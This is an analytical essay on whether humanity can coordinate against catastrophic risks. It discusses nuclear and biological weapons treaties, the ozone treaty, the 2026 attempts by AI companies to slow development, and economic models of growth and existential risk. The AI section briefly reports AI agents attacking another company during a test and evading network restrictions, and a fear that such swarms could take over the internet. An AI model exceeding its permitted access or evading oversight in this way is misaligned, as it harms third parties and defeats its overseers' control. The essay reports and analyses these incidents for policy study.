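The world took something close to the Texan risk. In June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority should control all nuclear work that could lead to a bomb. It would inspect every country, and no great power could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its own bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first and refused to give up its veto. Each position made sense to the side that held it, since the Soviet terms required the Americans to give up their monopoly in return for only a promise, and the American plan required the Soviets to stop their own programme while a rival still had the weapon. The talks were deadlocked by the end of the year, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

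Bostrom writes that there were 70,000 nuclear warheads at the peak of the Cold War, and that control over them was looser than the image of one leader with one button suggests. For much of the period, American presidents delegated launch authority several levels down the chain of command. During the August 1991 coup attempt in Moscow, the plotters held all three of the Soviet Union's nuclear briefcases.

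Even so, nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since the bombing of Nagasaki. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only nine have them today. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, deserves part of the credit. It allows five countries to keep nuclear weapons while they negotiate towards disarmament, and every other member promises never to acquire them. Inspectors check that those members do not divert material from civilian plants to weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. South Africa dismantled its six bombs before joining in 1991.

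The countries with the largest arsenals have kept their side of the bargain less well. The world still has about 12,000 warheads, and Bostrom calls disarmament limited, although he estimates that eliminating most nuclear weapons could have saved more than ten trillion dollars. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range forces, allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads and let each inspect the other's bases. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the Covid pandemic, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. After that, no treaty required either country to stay within the limits, though either could choose to.

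### How much of the outcome was luck

Several Cold War incidents could have led to nuclear war. In November 1979, American warning computers showed a massive Soviet attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live system. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system wrongly reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have involved many more missiles. By some accounts, a Soviet submarine captain wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban missile crisis until another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it.

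How much luck humanity needed depends on how close each incident came to war. If there were five such incidents and each had a 10 per cent chance of ending in nuclear war, humanity had about a 59 per cent chance of escaping all five. If each had a one in three chance, the lower of Kennedy's odds for 1962, that chance would have been about 13 per cent.

These estimates may be too high. If Petrov had reported an attack, his superiors would still have had to believe him, and the Soviet leader would have had to order a launch within minutes. Governments also learned from their mistakes. Washington and Moscow set up a direct line in 1963, and the United States put coded locks on many of its nuclear weapons.

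Luck can explain why a particular alarm did not start a war, but it does not explain well why dozens of countries able to build a bomb have not done so for more than half a century. Alliances, inspections and the treaty all helped to restrain them. In 1945 Russell saw a choice between abolishing great wars and the end of civilisation, and he overlooked how long limited coordination could hold off disaster.

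He may still be right in the long run. If the chance of nuclear war is 0.5 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding one was about 67 per cent over the past 81 years, but is only about 8 per cent over the next 500. Such a war would not necessarily be an existential catastrophe, but the risk would recur every year.

### Why one treaty failed and another worked

Whether states keep an agreement depends partly on who would gain by cheating, whether anyone would notice, and how much states give up by complying. Under nuclear disarmament, a state that hid a few bombs while its rivals destroyed theirs would gain enormous power, and a state that complied would give up what it regarded as its main protection. Others can detect a nuclear test or a large enrichment plant, but a stored warhead is small and easy to hide. A state gives up much less by promising never to build a bomb, especially if it has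 a nuclear-armed ally, and more states have kept that promise.

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 and prohibits states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no system of inspections. The United States gave up little by complying, since it had ended its own programme in 1969, partly because it already had nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly expanded its programme, largely through Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people. According to Ladish, the Soviets justified the work by their fear of an American programme.

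Outsiders could not prove that the Soviet Union was developing biological weapons. When anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the weapons programme only after one of its scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. It could be kept secret because a laboratory needs much the same equipment to make a vaccine as to make a weapon. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft system for inspecting such sites, arguing that it would miss cheats and expose commercial secrets.

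Russell's objection to paper prohibitions fits this case very well, since one of the two superpowers broke the convention on a huge scale for 17 years and faced almost no consequences. The convention still has some value, because no state now admits to having biological weapons, and a government that wants them has to hide the work from its own citizens as well as from foreigners.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and related chemicals, which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans. These gases damage the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Every member of the United Nations has joined, and countries have cut their use of the restricted chemicals by about 99 per cent. Scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040.

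States had little to gain by cheating on this agreement. An official American analysis found that the United States would benefit from cutting its own use of CFCs even if no other country did. Countries that stayed out could not buy the chemicals from members, and poorer countries received money and extra time. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, could expect to sell the substitutes. Unlike the climate measure in the previous section's example, cutting CFCs cost so little that a large country's own share of the benefit exceeded the cost.

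Cheating was also easy to detect, because the gases mix into air that anyone can sample without permission to enter a factory. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell again.

Given these cases, "dis-coordinated humanity" seems too general a description. In the same two decades, the same governments failed badly to control biological weapons but succeeded in protecting the ozone layer. How much danger coordination prevents depends heavily on the technology, and it is likely to prevent the least when a technology has military value and can be developed in ordinary-looking buildings. Anyone who cites the ozone treaty as proof that humanity will manage the next dangerous invention would therefore need to show that the invention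 is as visible and as easy to give up as a spray-can propellant.

### Flint's test of a technology's pace

In *AI Risk for Epistemic Minimalists*, Flint proposed a test of coordination that people can apply while a technology is still spreading, whereas judgments based on old treaties come too late to help with a new technology. The test compares the pace at which companies introduce the technology with the pace that supply and demand alone would produce. If the two match, probably nobody is coordinating the pace.

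It would be a remarkable coincidence if a wise and united humanity studied every possible pace of technological development and chose the one the market would have set anyway. Flint asks readers to imagine a world that rolled out nuclear weapons at whatever rate ordinary economic incentives dictated, which few people would take as a sign of careful planning. In 2021 he could see no gap between the actual pace of machine learning, the main method of building AI, and the pace the market would set.

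He cautions that the test works in only one direction. A gap would not prove that humanity was coordinating well, because it might result from haphazard regulation of haphazard development.

Flint also grants that people may coordinate on something other than pace. Airlines, for example, buy new aircraft when it is profitable, but only types that regulators have certified. In *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026), Nick Reese, a former American security official, also drew a comparison with airlines, suggesting that success in AI be judged by the absence of crashes. A technology could fail Flint's test and still be safe if its makers kept to standards as strict as those for aircraft.

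The economic pace is also hard to determine because some caution is profitable. Companies that have accidents lose customers and staff and face lawsuits. A carmaker that stops a production line to fix faulty brakes is acting in its own interest, without coordinating with anyone.

### The attempts to slow AI in 2026

AI companies began to discuss their pace openly in 2026. In July, 1,171 of their employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that the world lacked the technical and governance tools to deliberately set the pace of the whole field. They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop these tools. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of its rival Anthropic.

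There had been an example of that pressure in February. Semafor reported that Anthropic had withdrawn a promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, the company would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

OpenAI paused some AI development after a serious incident. In July, during a cybersecurity test, a swarm of its AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had stopped part of its training for two weeks. In September, after another agent evaded network restrictions, OpenAI announced a wider pause in work on its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume training only when confident it had additional safeguards.

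Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like OpenAI's could take over much of the internet. He thought an extra year or two, if researchers used it well, could greatly reduce the danger. His plan had three steps:

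1. Each company would give independent evaluators the same kind of access as its employees. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, with help from governments where competition law stood in the way.
3. Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, and would take seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

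According to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September. Huamani and Chan listed the remaining obstacles, including competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit, and opposition from President Trump. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that a commercial race was dangerous but objected to letting the industry police itself, noting that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

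Governments then became involved in a limited way. In late September, the United States and China announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue. On 29 September, six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Hiscott and Hendrycks describe as a set of voluntary commitments (*AISN #83*, 2026). Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December, officials and the companies set dates for meeting those commitments. The companies are to hire external auditors by the end of the year and have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Each will also "aim" to have a board committee review its compliance by the January date. None of these milestones limits how fast a company may develop AI.

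On 30 November Anthropic announced a delay of its own. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, the company postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and make the model's behaviour match human intentions more closely. In the essay announcing the delay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei also proposed principles for a federal law, including mandatory tests and a speed limit on using AI to build more powerful AI.

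### One company's pause and a limit on all

A single company's pause may hardly slow the field. Suppose the leading company is two weeks ahead of its closest rival and delays its next model by six weeks. If the rival carries on, the most advanced AI arrives only two weeks late, and the company that paused is now four weeks behind. If both delay by six weeks, the most advanced AI arrives six weeks late and neither loses its place. As in the public-goods examples, the company that pauses alone bears most of the burden for little of the benefit.

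The example fits the industry fairly well. Amodei wrote that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese developers. An agreement among all American companies could therefore gain roughly that much time, unless China also slowed down or fell further behind. Amodei wants to lengthen the American lead by blocking exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

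Six weeks is also short given how much AI progress has recently sped up. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined internal data from Anthropic and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, a company that did no work for six weeks of the year would still make about as much progress in the other 46 weeks as it used to make in 92.

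Outsiders also have difficulty checking a pause. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that only Anthropic knew the original training date, and that Anthropic alone will decide when its safety work is good enough for training to proceed. Meanwhile, the company kept releasing products. The blogger accepts that some delay probably happened, because Anthropic mentioned one in its share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

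It is also unclear whether the delay was a sacrifice. WPXI reports that Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. Tech Trenches notes that a major stock index was adding the company that day, which forced some funds to buy, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors judged the delay. If caution does please investors and customers, a pause may be part of the economic default that Flint described rather than evidence of coordination.

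InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports Amodei's argument that a single company abandoning its voluntary commitments could endanger the public. His proposed law would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait on its own. The difference roughly indicates how much further he would go if his rivals had to wait too.

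Some critics want stronger limits. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead. It would therefore probably require an agreement with China. He would pause research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to it. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that members of Congress Greg Casar and Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on AI too powerful for humans to control.

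Another criticism is that Anthropic's strategy intensifies the AI race. Amodei hopes to start a "race to the top", in which a successful company shows that safe practices are possible and others adopt them to attract staff and customers. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi replies that rivals are then likely to copy the speed as well as the safety practices, which is not worth it if those practices are still inadequate.

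By early December 2026, Flint's observation from 2021 was no longer quite accurate, because at least two leading companies had at times trained AI more slowly than they could have. But no agreement set a pace for all the companies, let alone for both the United States and China. The proposals do show that people can recognise a coordination problem and describe a remedy before a catastrophe, as Bohr and Baruch had done by 1946.

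### What would count as enough coordination

All of these agreements fall far short of Bostrom's standard, which requires humanity to leave the semi-anarchic default condition. States would need to be able to prevent almost any individual from committing a catastrophic crime, and the world would need a reliable way to prevent states from committing one.

Nick Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what extreme preventive policing might involve. Everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software scans the recordings for suspicious activity, and officers watch the ones it flags. He calculates that this would take less than 1 per cent of world output if it cost $140 per person a year.

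Even if such a system wrongly accused only one person in 10,000, it would accuse 800,000 innocent people worldwide, or 100 for each of the roughly 8,000 people in the apocalyptic residual. Bostrom thinks the public would probably accept imprisoning people at that ratio after terrorists had destroyed a few great cities.

Policing would do little to prevent a war between states. Bostrom notes that governments with more control over their populations have fought bloodier wars, because they could raise more taxes and conscript more soldiers. Preventing such wars would require a global authority that could ban a weapon and inspect every country. Alternatively, the authority could perhaps keep nuclear weapons to stop anyone from rearming, much as Maugham suggested in 1945. It would also have to deal with any state that refused to police its own citizens, since one laboratory there could start a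 global pandemic. Bostrom says a single dominant superpower could take the place of a world government for the narrow purpose of preventing devastation.

Bostrom doubts that there would be time to create such powers after a specific danger appears. The superpowers lived with an obvious nuclear threat for decades and still achieved only limited disarmament, and a dangerous biological method could spread online within hours of its discovery. He therefore considers building a surveillance system in advance and keeping it mostly switched off.

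### The danger of lasting tyranny

These powers could themselves cause an existential catastrophe. A world government that enslaved people for ever would destroy humanity's prospects as surely as would many disasters that killed most people. Bostrom acknowledges that surveillance could help a despot prevent rebellion or let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone else. If a world government adopted a harmful ideology, people would have no other country in which to try something better.

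Past dictatorships have often fallen to foreign enemies or revolts. A world state that watched everyone would have no foreign enemies and could detect a revolt early, so it would have fewer weaknesses than any past tyranny. Its rule still might not be permanent, because its rulers would grow old and quarrel.

Keeping the system switched off would reduce the danger but not remove it. Bostrom quotes a warning by the writer Julian Sanchez that a surveillance network would be hard to dismantle, and too powerful if it fell into the wrong hands after years of lawful use. If the chance of this were 0.1 per cent a year, it would add up to almost 10 per cent over a century. Humanity would bear this risk even if nobody invented the technology the system was meant to guard against.

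Bostrom replies that engineers could design the system so that several independent bodies had to approve its use and officials saw only the information they needed. He adds that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one that frightened governments would build in a crisis. Even if the system did raise the risk of tyranny, he argues, it might be worthwhile if it prevented a greater danger.

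Whether these powers would be worthwhile depends on probabilities that nobody knows. Suppose that, leaving aside tyranny, the chance of existential catastrophe this century is 10 per cent without them and 4 per cent with them. They would then improve humanity's prospects only if the chance that they led to permanent tyranny was below about 6 per cent. People's estimates of that chance could easily fall on either side of 6 per cent, depending on how much they trust governments and fear engineered viruses. Bostrom does not say whether the benefits outweigh the dangers.

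Narrower measures carry much less risk of tyranny. Bostrom suggests background checks for staff in certain laboratories, better protection for whistleblowers, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a DNA-making machine. This last proposal would recreate some of the conditions that helped save the ozone layer, since governments would have only a few suppliers to watch and most researchers would lose little. It would protect only against dangers people had thought of, and it would not stop a state that wanted the weapon for itself.

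## Working out whether faster progress raises or lowers total risk

If the world is already dangerous, taking extra time to make AI safe adds risk, because humanity spends longer exposed to the weapons and pathogens it has now. This added risk is central to *Existential Risk and Growth*. In the December 2024 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that speeding up technology as a whole usually improves the odds of long-term survival, even if it makes the next few decades more dangerous.

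### Time spent at each level of technology

Their first model contains only state risk and no government policy. They assume that the level of technology, A, rises without limit and that the hazard rate, δ(A), depends only on A. A given level of technology can include both dangerous abilities, such as engineering pathogens, and protective ones, such as detecting new diseases quickly, and δ(A) reflects their net effect.

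If technology takes T years to cross some range of levels, and the hazard rate there is δ, that range adds δ × T to cumulative risk. Crossing a very small range dA takes dA divided by the speed of progress, dA/dt. Adding up all the ranges gives

X = ∫ δ(A) ÷ (dA/dt) dA.

Doubling the speed of progress halves the time humanity spends in each range of technological power, and so halves the risk from that range. This holds even where the hazard rate is rising, because humanity has to cross the range at some speed.

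At the opposite extreme, technological progress stops. If technology stays for ever at a level with a positive hazard rate, catastrophe is eventually certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its 1924 condition. The hazard rate may have been much lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and the hazards of biotechnology again. If such shocks kept recurring, one of these repeats would presumably end in catastrophe.

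The benefit of faster progress also depends on whether cumulative risk is finite. If it is, moving through any range of technology levels faster reduces it. If it is infinite, a temporary acceleration cannot make lasting survival possible, but a permanent one might. For example, suppose the hazard rate is proportional to 1/A, where A is the level of technology. The hazard rate falls too slowly for lasting survival to be possible if A grows in proportion to time, but fast enough if A grows with the square of time.

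### One example, four results

Suppose that, at the present pace, the world will face a hazard rate of 0.1 per cent a year for 100 years, then 0.5 per cent a year for another 100, and then be safe. Cumulative risk is 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6, and the chance of survival is about 55 per cent. At twice the pace, each period lasts 50 years, so cumulative risk falls to 0.3 and the chance of survival rises to 74 per cent.

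Faster progress would look like a mistake for more than a century. After 100 years, the faster world would have a 74 per cent chance of having survived, compared with 90 per cent for the slower world, which would only just be entering its dangerous period. The slower world's chance would not drop below the faster world's until after year 140. In their slides, Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that people who care mainly about the short term may have a reason to slow technology down.

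Suppose instead that the danger comes from two one-off steps, such as experiments that each have a 10 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. The chance of surviving both is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent, whether humanity takes the steps ten years apart or a thousand.

The last case keeps the original hazard rates, but safety depends on institutions that will mature in year 200 regardless of technology. Doubling the pace of technological progress brings the start of the dangerous period forward to year 50 but doesn't end it any sooner. The world faces an annual risk of 0.1 per cent for 50 years and 0.5 per cent for 150 years, so cumulative risk rises to 0.8 and the chance of survival falls to 45 per cent.

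| Case | Cumulative risk | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| Original pace | 0.6 | 55% |
| Double pace, safety arrives in year 100 | 0.3 | 74% |
| Two one-off steps of 10%, at any pace | 0.21 | 81% |
| Double pace, safety still arrives in year 200 | 0.8 | 45% |

Doubling the pace of progress would not raise total risk if it also made the institutions mature 40 years earlier, in year 160, and it would lower the risk if they matured even sooner. A temporary burst of progress could have the same effect as slow institutions, because the world would reach the dangerous level 50 years early but the protective technology would still not arrive until year 200.

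Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample of this kind to their own result. They let the hazard rate equal A × x, where A is the level of technology and x stands for policies and protective tools that improve on a fixed schedule, with x = 1/(1 + t)². If technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, cumulative risk is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14 per cent. If it grows as (1 + t) to the power 1.5, cumulative risk is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. Faster progress therefore raises total risk if safety improves on a fixed schedule, but lowers it if safety improves as technology advances. Their next model gives a reason to expect safety to improve with technology.

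### How wealth could pay for safety

In this model a society can give up some of its consumption to reduce the danger. The two equations are

hazard rate = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

consumption = A × x.

- A is the level of technology, measured by the most that people could consume with it.
- x is the share of that maximum which they do consume, between 0 and 1. They give up the rest for safety, for example by banning a risky production method or paying for pandemic detection.
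- α is the strength of technology's effect on danger. If A rises by 1 per cent and x stays the same, the hazard rate rises by about α per cent.
- β is the strength of restraint. If x falls by 1 per cent, the hazard rate falls by about β per cent.
- δ̄ is a constant that sets the overall scale.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that α is above zero, so technology always makes the world more dangerous unless people respond. This concedes a good deal to pessimists such as Flint. They also assume that β is larger than α, so people can always reduce the danger by holding consumption constant and spending every gain on safety. If α = 1 and β = 2, for example, doubling technology doubles the hazard rate when people show no restraint. If they instead keep consuming the same amount, x halves, and the hazard rate falls to 2 × (½)² = ½ of its original level.

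A planner chooses x at every moment, weighing consumption now against the chance of losing the future. The choice also depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If γ = 1.5, someone whose consumption doubles values one more unit about 35 per cent as much as before.

In a poor society, extra consumption is worth a great deal and the future is worth relatively little, so the planner sets x at 1 and the hazard rate rises with technology. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. Eventually the planner starts giving up consumption for safety, and the hazard rate begins to fall. Economists call this kind of rise and fall a Kuznets curve. Many of them have looked for one in pollution, which tends to get worse as a country industrialises and improve once its people can afford clean air.

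The simulation uses α = 1, β = 2, γ = 1.5 and technology growth of 2 per cent a year, so technology doubles about every 35 years. Year 0 is 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. At first, each doubling of technology also doubles the hazard rate, which reaches 0.1 per cent a year in 2024 and peaks around 2049. In the long run, the planner cuts x by about a third with each doubling. Consumption still rises by about 32 per cent, while the hazard rate falls by about 13 per cent.

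In this simulation, humanity's chance of lasting survival from 2024 onwards is about 65 per cent, and a sudden ten-year leap in technology would add about 0.7 percentage points. These figures are not forecasts, since the date of peak risk was chosen partly to make the graph clear. The simulation does show that the danger could last long after the peak, as only about 0.03 of the roughly 0.43 cumulative risk remaining in 2024 comes before it.

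It also requires people to eventually give up nearly everything that technology would let them consume, as x halves about every 58 years in the long run. For comparison, world consumption is about $72.5 trillion a year, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020. They think that figure greatly understates the relevant spending, because it leaves out the cost of regulations and of measures that also prevent smaller disasters.

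Wealth makes lasting survival possible in this model only if γ is above 1. If γ is lower, people keep wanting more consumption so strongly that the hazard rate never falls fast enough. Several economic studies cited in the paper put γ above 1. Progress also can't slow too much. With the simulation's values, technology has to grow faster than the fifth power of time for the planner to become rich fast enough to keep cumulative risk finite.

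Besides shortening the time spent at each level of technology, acceleration makes survival more valuable today, because people can expect a richer future. A planner who has begun to restrict dangerous activities will therefore restrict them more, even before the extra wealth arrives.

### When the steps themselves are dangerous

Apart from the two one-off steps, everything so far assumes that the danger depends on the level of technology. To include transition risk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner multiply the hazard rate by the speed of progress raised to a power, (dA/dt)^ζ. If people do not change their precautions, doubling the speed multiplies the risk over any given amount of progress by 2^(ζ−1).

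When ζ is 1, speed does not affect total risk, as in the example with two experiments. When ζ is 2, doubling the speed doubles the risk. This could happen if laboratories working at the same time had no chance to learn from one another's accidents. When ζ is 0.5, doubling the speed reduces the risk by about 29 per cent, because running experiments together is safer than running them one after another.

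Transition risk is easily mistaken for state risk. *AI acceleration*, a Faster, please! newsletter article about the 2024 paper, says that if developing AI safely takes ten steps, taking them in five years instead of 20 means less exposure to danger. That is correct for state risk, which depends on how long people wait between steps. But if the danger is transition risk, and each step carries its own 1 per cent risk, the chance of getting through all ten is about 90 per cent on either schedule.

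A planner who responds to the danger can change these results. Faster progress makes each moment more dangerous, which gives the planner a reason to take more precautions. Once precautions have begun, a brief acceleration lowers cumulative transition risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 when β = 2 and γ = 1.5. According to the paper, this formula exaggerates the effect because it assumes that one safety measure can cover every experiment under way. That is true of testing wastewater for new diseases, but every laboratory needs its own protective equipment.

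If all risk were transitional, the safest course would be to stop completely. The case for continuing therefore depends on there being some state risk, and the balance between the two kinds of risk became central in the revised paper.

### The revision of December 2025

In the 2024 paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask whether an acceleration raises or lowers risk. In the new version, they ask which growth rate minimises risk. That rate is typically above zero and, according to their abstract, "may easily be high". Faster growth increases consumption and reduces cumulative risk up to that rate, beyond which more consumption comes with more risk. They also criticise earlier economic work for assuming that a world without progress is perfectly safe.

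2PM's *Strategy* (2026), an article on a business blog, quotes an explanation that if doubling the rate of experiments more than doubles the hazard rate, faster growth increases transition risk while it reduces state risk. There may then be a limit to how fast humanity can safely progress, but the safest rate is above zero as long as there is any state risk.

The four-case example can be extended to show this. Suppose that, at the original pace, state risk still contributes 0.6 to cumulative risk and transition risk contributes another 0.2, with ζ = 2. At s times the original pace, cumulative risk is then 0.6/s + 0.2s. The chance of survival is 27 per cent at half the original pace, 45 per cent at the original pace, 50 per cent at double and 45 per cent again at triple. The safest pace is about 1.7 times the original.

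If state risk were a hundredth as large, however, the safest pace would be about a sixth of the original. So even if the safest growth rate is above zero, it may be far below the present one. 2PM overlooks this when it concludes that slower progress usually makes civilisation more likely to fail. Knowing whether to speed up or slow down requires an estimate of how much of today's danger would remain if progress stopped.

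### What would remain if progress stopped

Aschenbrenner, under the user name leopold, announced the first draft of the paper in a forum post, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (leopold, 2019). A commenter, riceissa, doubted that a world without growth would stay as dangerous as the draft implied, since nobody would be inventing new dangerous technologies. Ord's estimates imply a chance of about 19 per cent that humans cause an existential catastrophe within 100 years. When riceissa removed most of the risk from future technologies, the chance fell to between 0.3 and 4 per cent.

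Trammell, who had supervised the draft, replied that Ord's figure is the risk over the whole century, not today's hazard rate, and comes mostly from developments Ord expects later. Trammell guessed that if today's rate were 1 per cent a century, existing dangers such as nuclear stockpiles would account for perhaps 0.8 percentage points of it, so stopping research would remove only the other 0.2.

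He is right that, on this assumption, stopping would have little immediate effect, but by his numbers a 100-year pause would also add only 0.8 per cent to the risk. If people used that century to reduce the danger ahead from 19 per cent to below about 18.3 per cent, the pause would lower total risk. A comment in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth* similarly suggests that stagnation might be better if risk is low now and a high peak lies ahead.

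Stagnation could not keep risk low for ever, since at 0.8 per cent a century the cumulative risk would match Ord's 19 per cent after about 2,600 years. A pause also achieves nothing if people come out of it no better prepared, because the same peak in risk is still ahead. The risk added by waiting depends heavily on the present hazard rate, which in the simulation is 0.1 per cent a year, about ten times Trammell's earlier figure. At that rate, a pause of a century would have to reduce the danger ahead from 19 per cent to about 10 per cent to be worthwhile.

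### Shulman's objection to the single planner

The researcher Carl Shulman criticised the 2019 draft for treating the world's safety policy as one collective decision about how much consumption to give up. Another commenter on leopold's post quoted him as saying that this means "assuming away approximately all of the problem". A world that decided this way would have no nuclear arsenals, because nobody would pay for weapons to use against themselves. It would have invested enough after SARS to stop Covid-19 early, and would spend far more on clean energy research.

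Shulman gives two reasons why the real world behaves differently. First, safety is a global public good, so even the largest country receives only a small share of the benefit, and politicians care more about their own careers than about the nation. Second, states fear one another, and a government that expects to be conquered will develop a dangerous weapon however rich its citizens are.

The 2024 paper also has a single planner, so the objection applies to it too. His first reason implies that safety would be delayed, but not necessarily prevented. Suppose each government responds to danger as the planner does but counts only its own country's share of the benefit, 5 per cent. With the simulation's values, technology would have to be about seven times as advanced before restraint seemed worthwhile, which would postpone the peak by roughly a century. The hazard rate would reach about 1.2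 per cent a year instead of less than 0.2, and the chance of lasting survival from 2024 would drop from 65 per cent to less than 10. Faster growth would still help such a world, because its governments would become more cautious as they grew richer.

The second reason is more damaging, because fear of a rival stops governments from becoming more cautious as they grow richer. If no amount of wealth persuades them to hold back, the hazard rate in this model keeps rising with technology, so catastrophe is certain and faster progress can only bring it sooner. If rivals eventually made peace for reasons unrelated to wealth, the world would resemble the last of the four cases, and faster progress would raise the risk of catastrophe before then.

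Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their result may weaken or even reverse if policy is not optimal. They argue that slowing technology would reduce cumulative risk only if policy failed badly enough, and for long enough, to outweigh the benefits of growth. Such a failure is easy to imagine, because nuclear arms racing has gone on for most of the time since 1945.

One of their own figures also supports Shulman. To show that safety spending has diminishing returns, they use an estimate by Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley that $400 billion of well-chosen spending would reduce the risk of existential catastrophe over the next decade from 1.85 per cent to 1.75 per cent or less. That spending is about 0.06 per cent of the world's consumption over the decade, and it would cut the risk by at least a twentieth. A planner like the one in the model would already have spent the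 money.

### Thorstad's objection and the missing evidence

All of this matters for lasting survival only if the dangerous period ends. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argues that high estimates of existential risk tend to weaken the case for reducing it, unless risk soon falls to a low level and stays there. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent in every century. Humanity would then complete four more centuries on average. Removing this century's risk entirely would add only one more, because the danger would return in the next. The future is long enough to justify extraordinary efforts now only if later centuries are much safer, and Thorstad thinks people have mostly asserted this without defending it.

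According to the *Summary* of his later paper *High risk, low reward*, he considers the Kuznets curve the best argument for a time of perils. But he objects that Aschenbrenner's 2020 model makes risk depend on consumption, whereas the most worrying risks probably come from the growth of technology. People who tire of consumption might then keep inventing while producing less of everything else.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their present model answers him, because the hazard rate now depends directly on A. The reply is fair, but they still assume that a society can make any level of technology as safe as it likes by giving up enough consumption, which is more plausible for some dangers than for others. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 3* defends the older approach by arguing that ideas do no direct damage, since a civilisation could know how to make nuclear weapons and never build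 any. That argument works when building the weapon takes a large industry, which a government can see and close, but not for Bostrom's easy nukes, where knowledge is nearly all that an attacker needs. β would then be small, and if it were smaller than α, catastrophe would be unavoidable in the model unless consumption fell to zero.

The model therefore shows how a time of perils could come about, which nobody had worked out properly before, but not that we are living in one. Nobody has measured α or β for the whole range of technologies that matter. Without the policy model, people who wanted to reduce risk by speeding up progress would be acting, in the paper's words, on "blind hope" that the trend eventually reverses. The policy model gives them a mechanism to hope for, but governments' record so far is mixed evidence that it works. Rich countries have cleaned up their air and saved the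 ozone layer, but they have also kept thousands of nuclear warheads.

### If only some technologies speed up

The result also depends on what counts as acceleration. Trammell and Aschenbrenner mean faster movement along the path technology would have taken anyway, with every invention arriving earlier and in the same order. They state that their result does not cover bringing some technologies forward without the others. Funding a dangerous invention that nobody would otherwise have made, or speeding one up without speeding up the defences against it, may well increase cumulative risk.

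No real policy speeds up everything equally. A subsidy goes to particular fields, and a new research tool helps some kinds of work more than others. According to his page at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, Philip Trammell is studying how far research depends on experiments that must be done one after another, and how the speed and order of inventions affect catastrophic risk. The two subjects are connected. If better computers let scientists design new viruses in days, but testing each vaccine on people still took months, a general increase in computing power would speed up virus design more than vaccine development.

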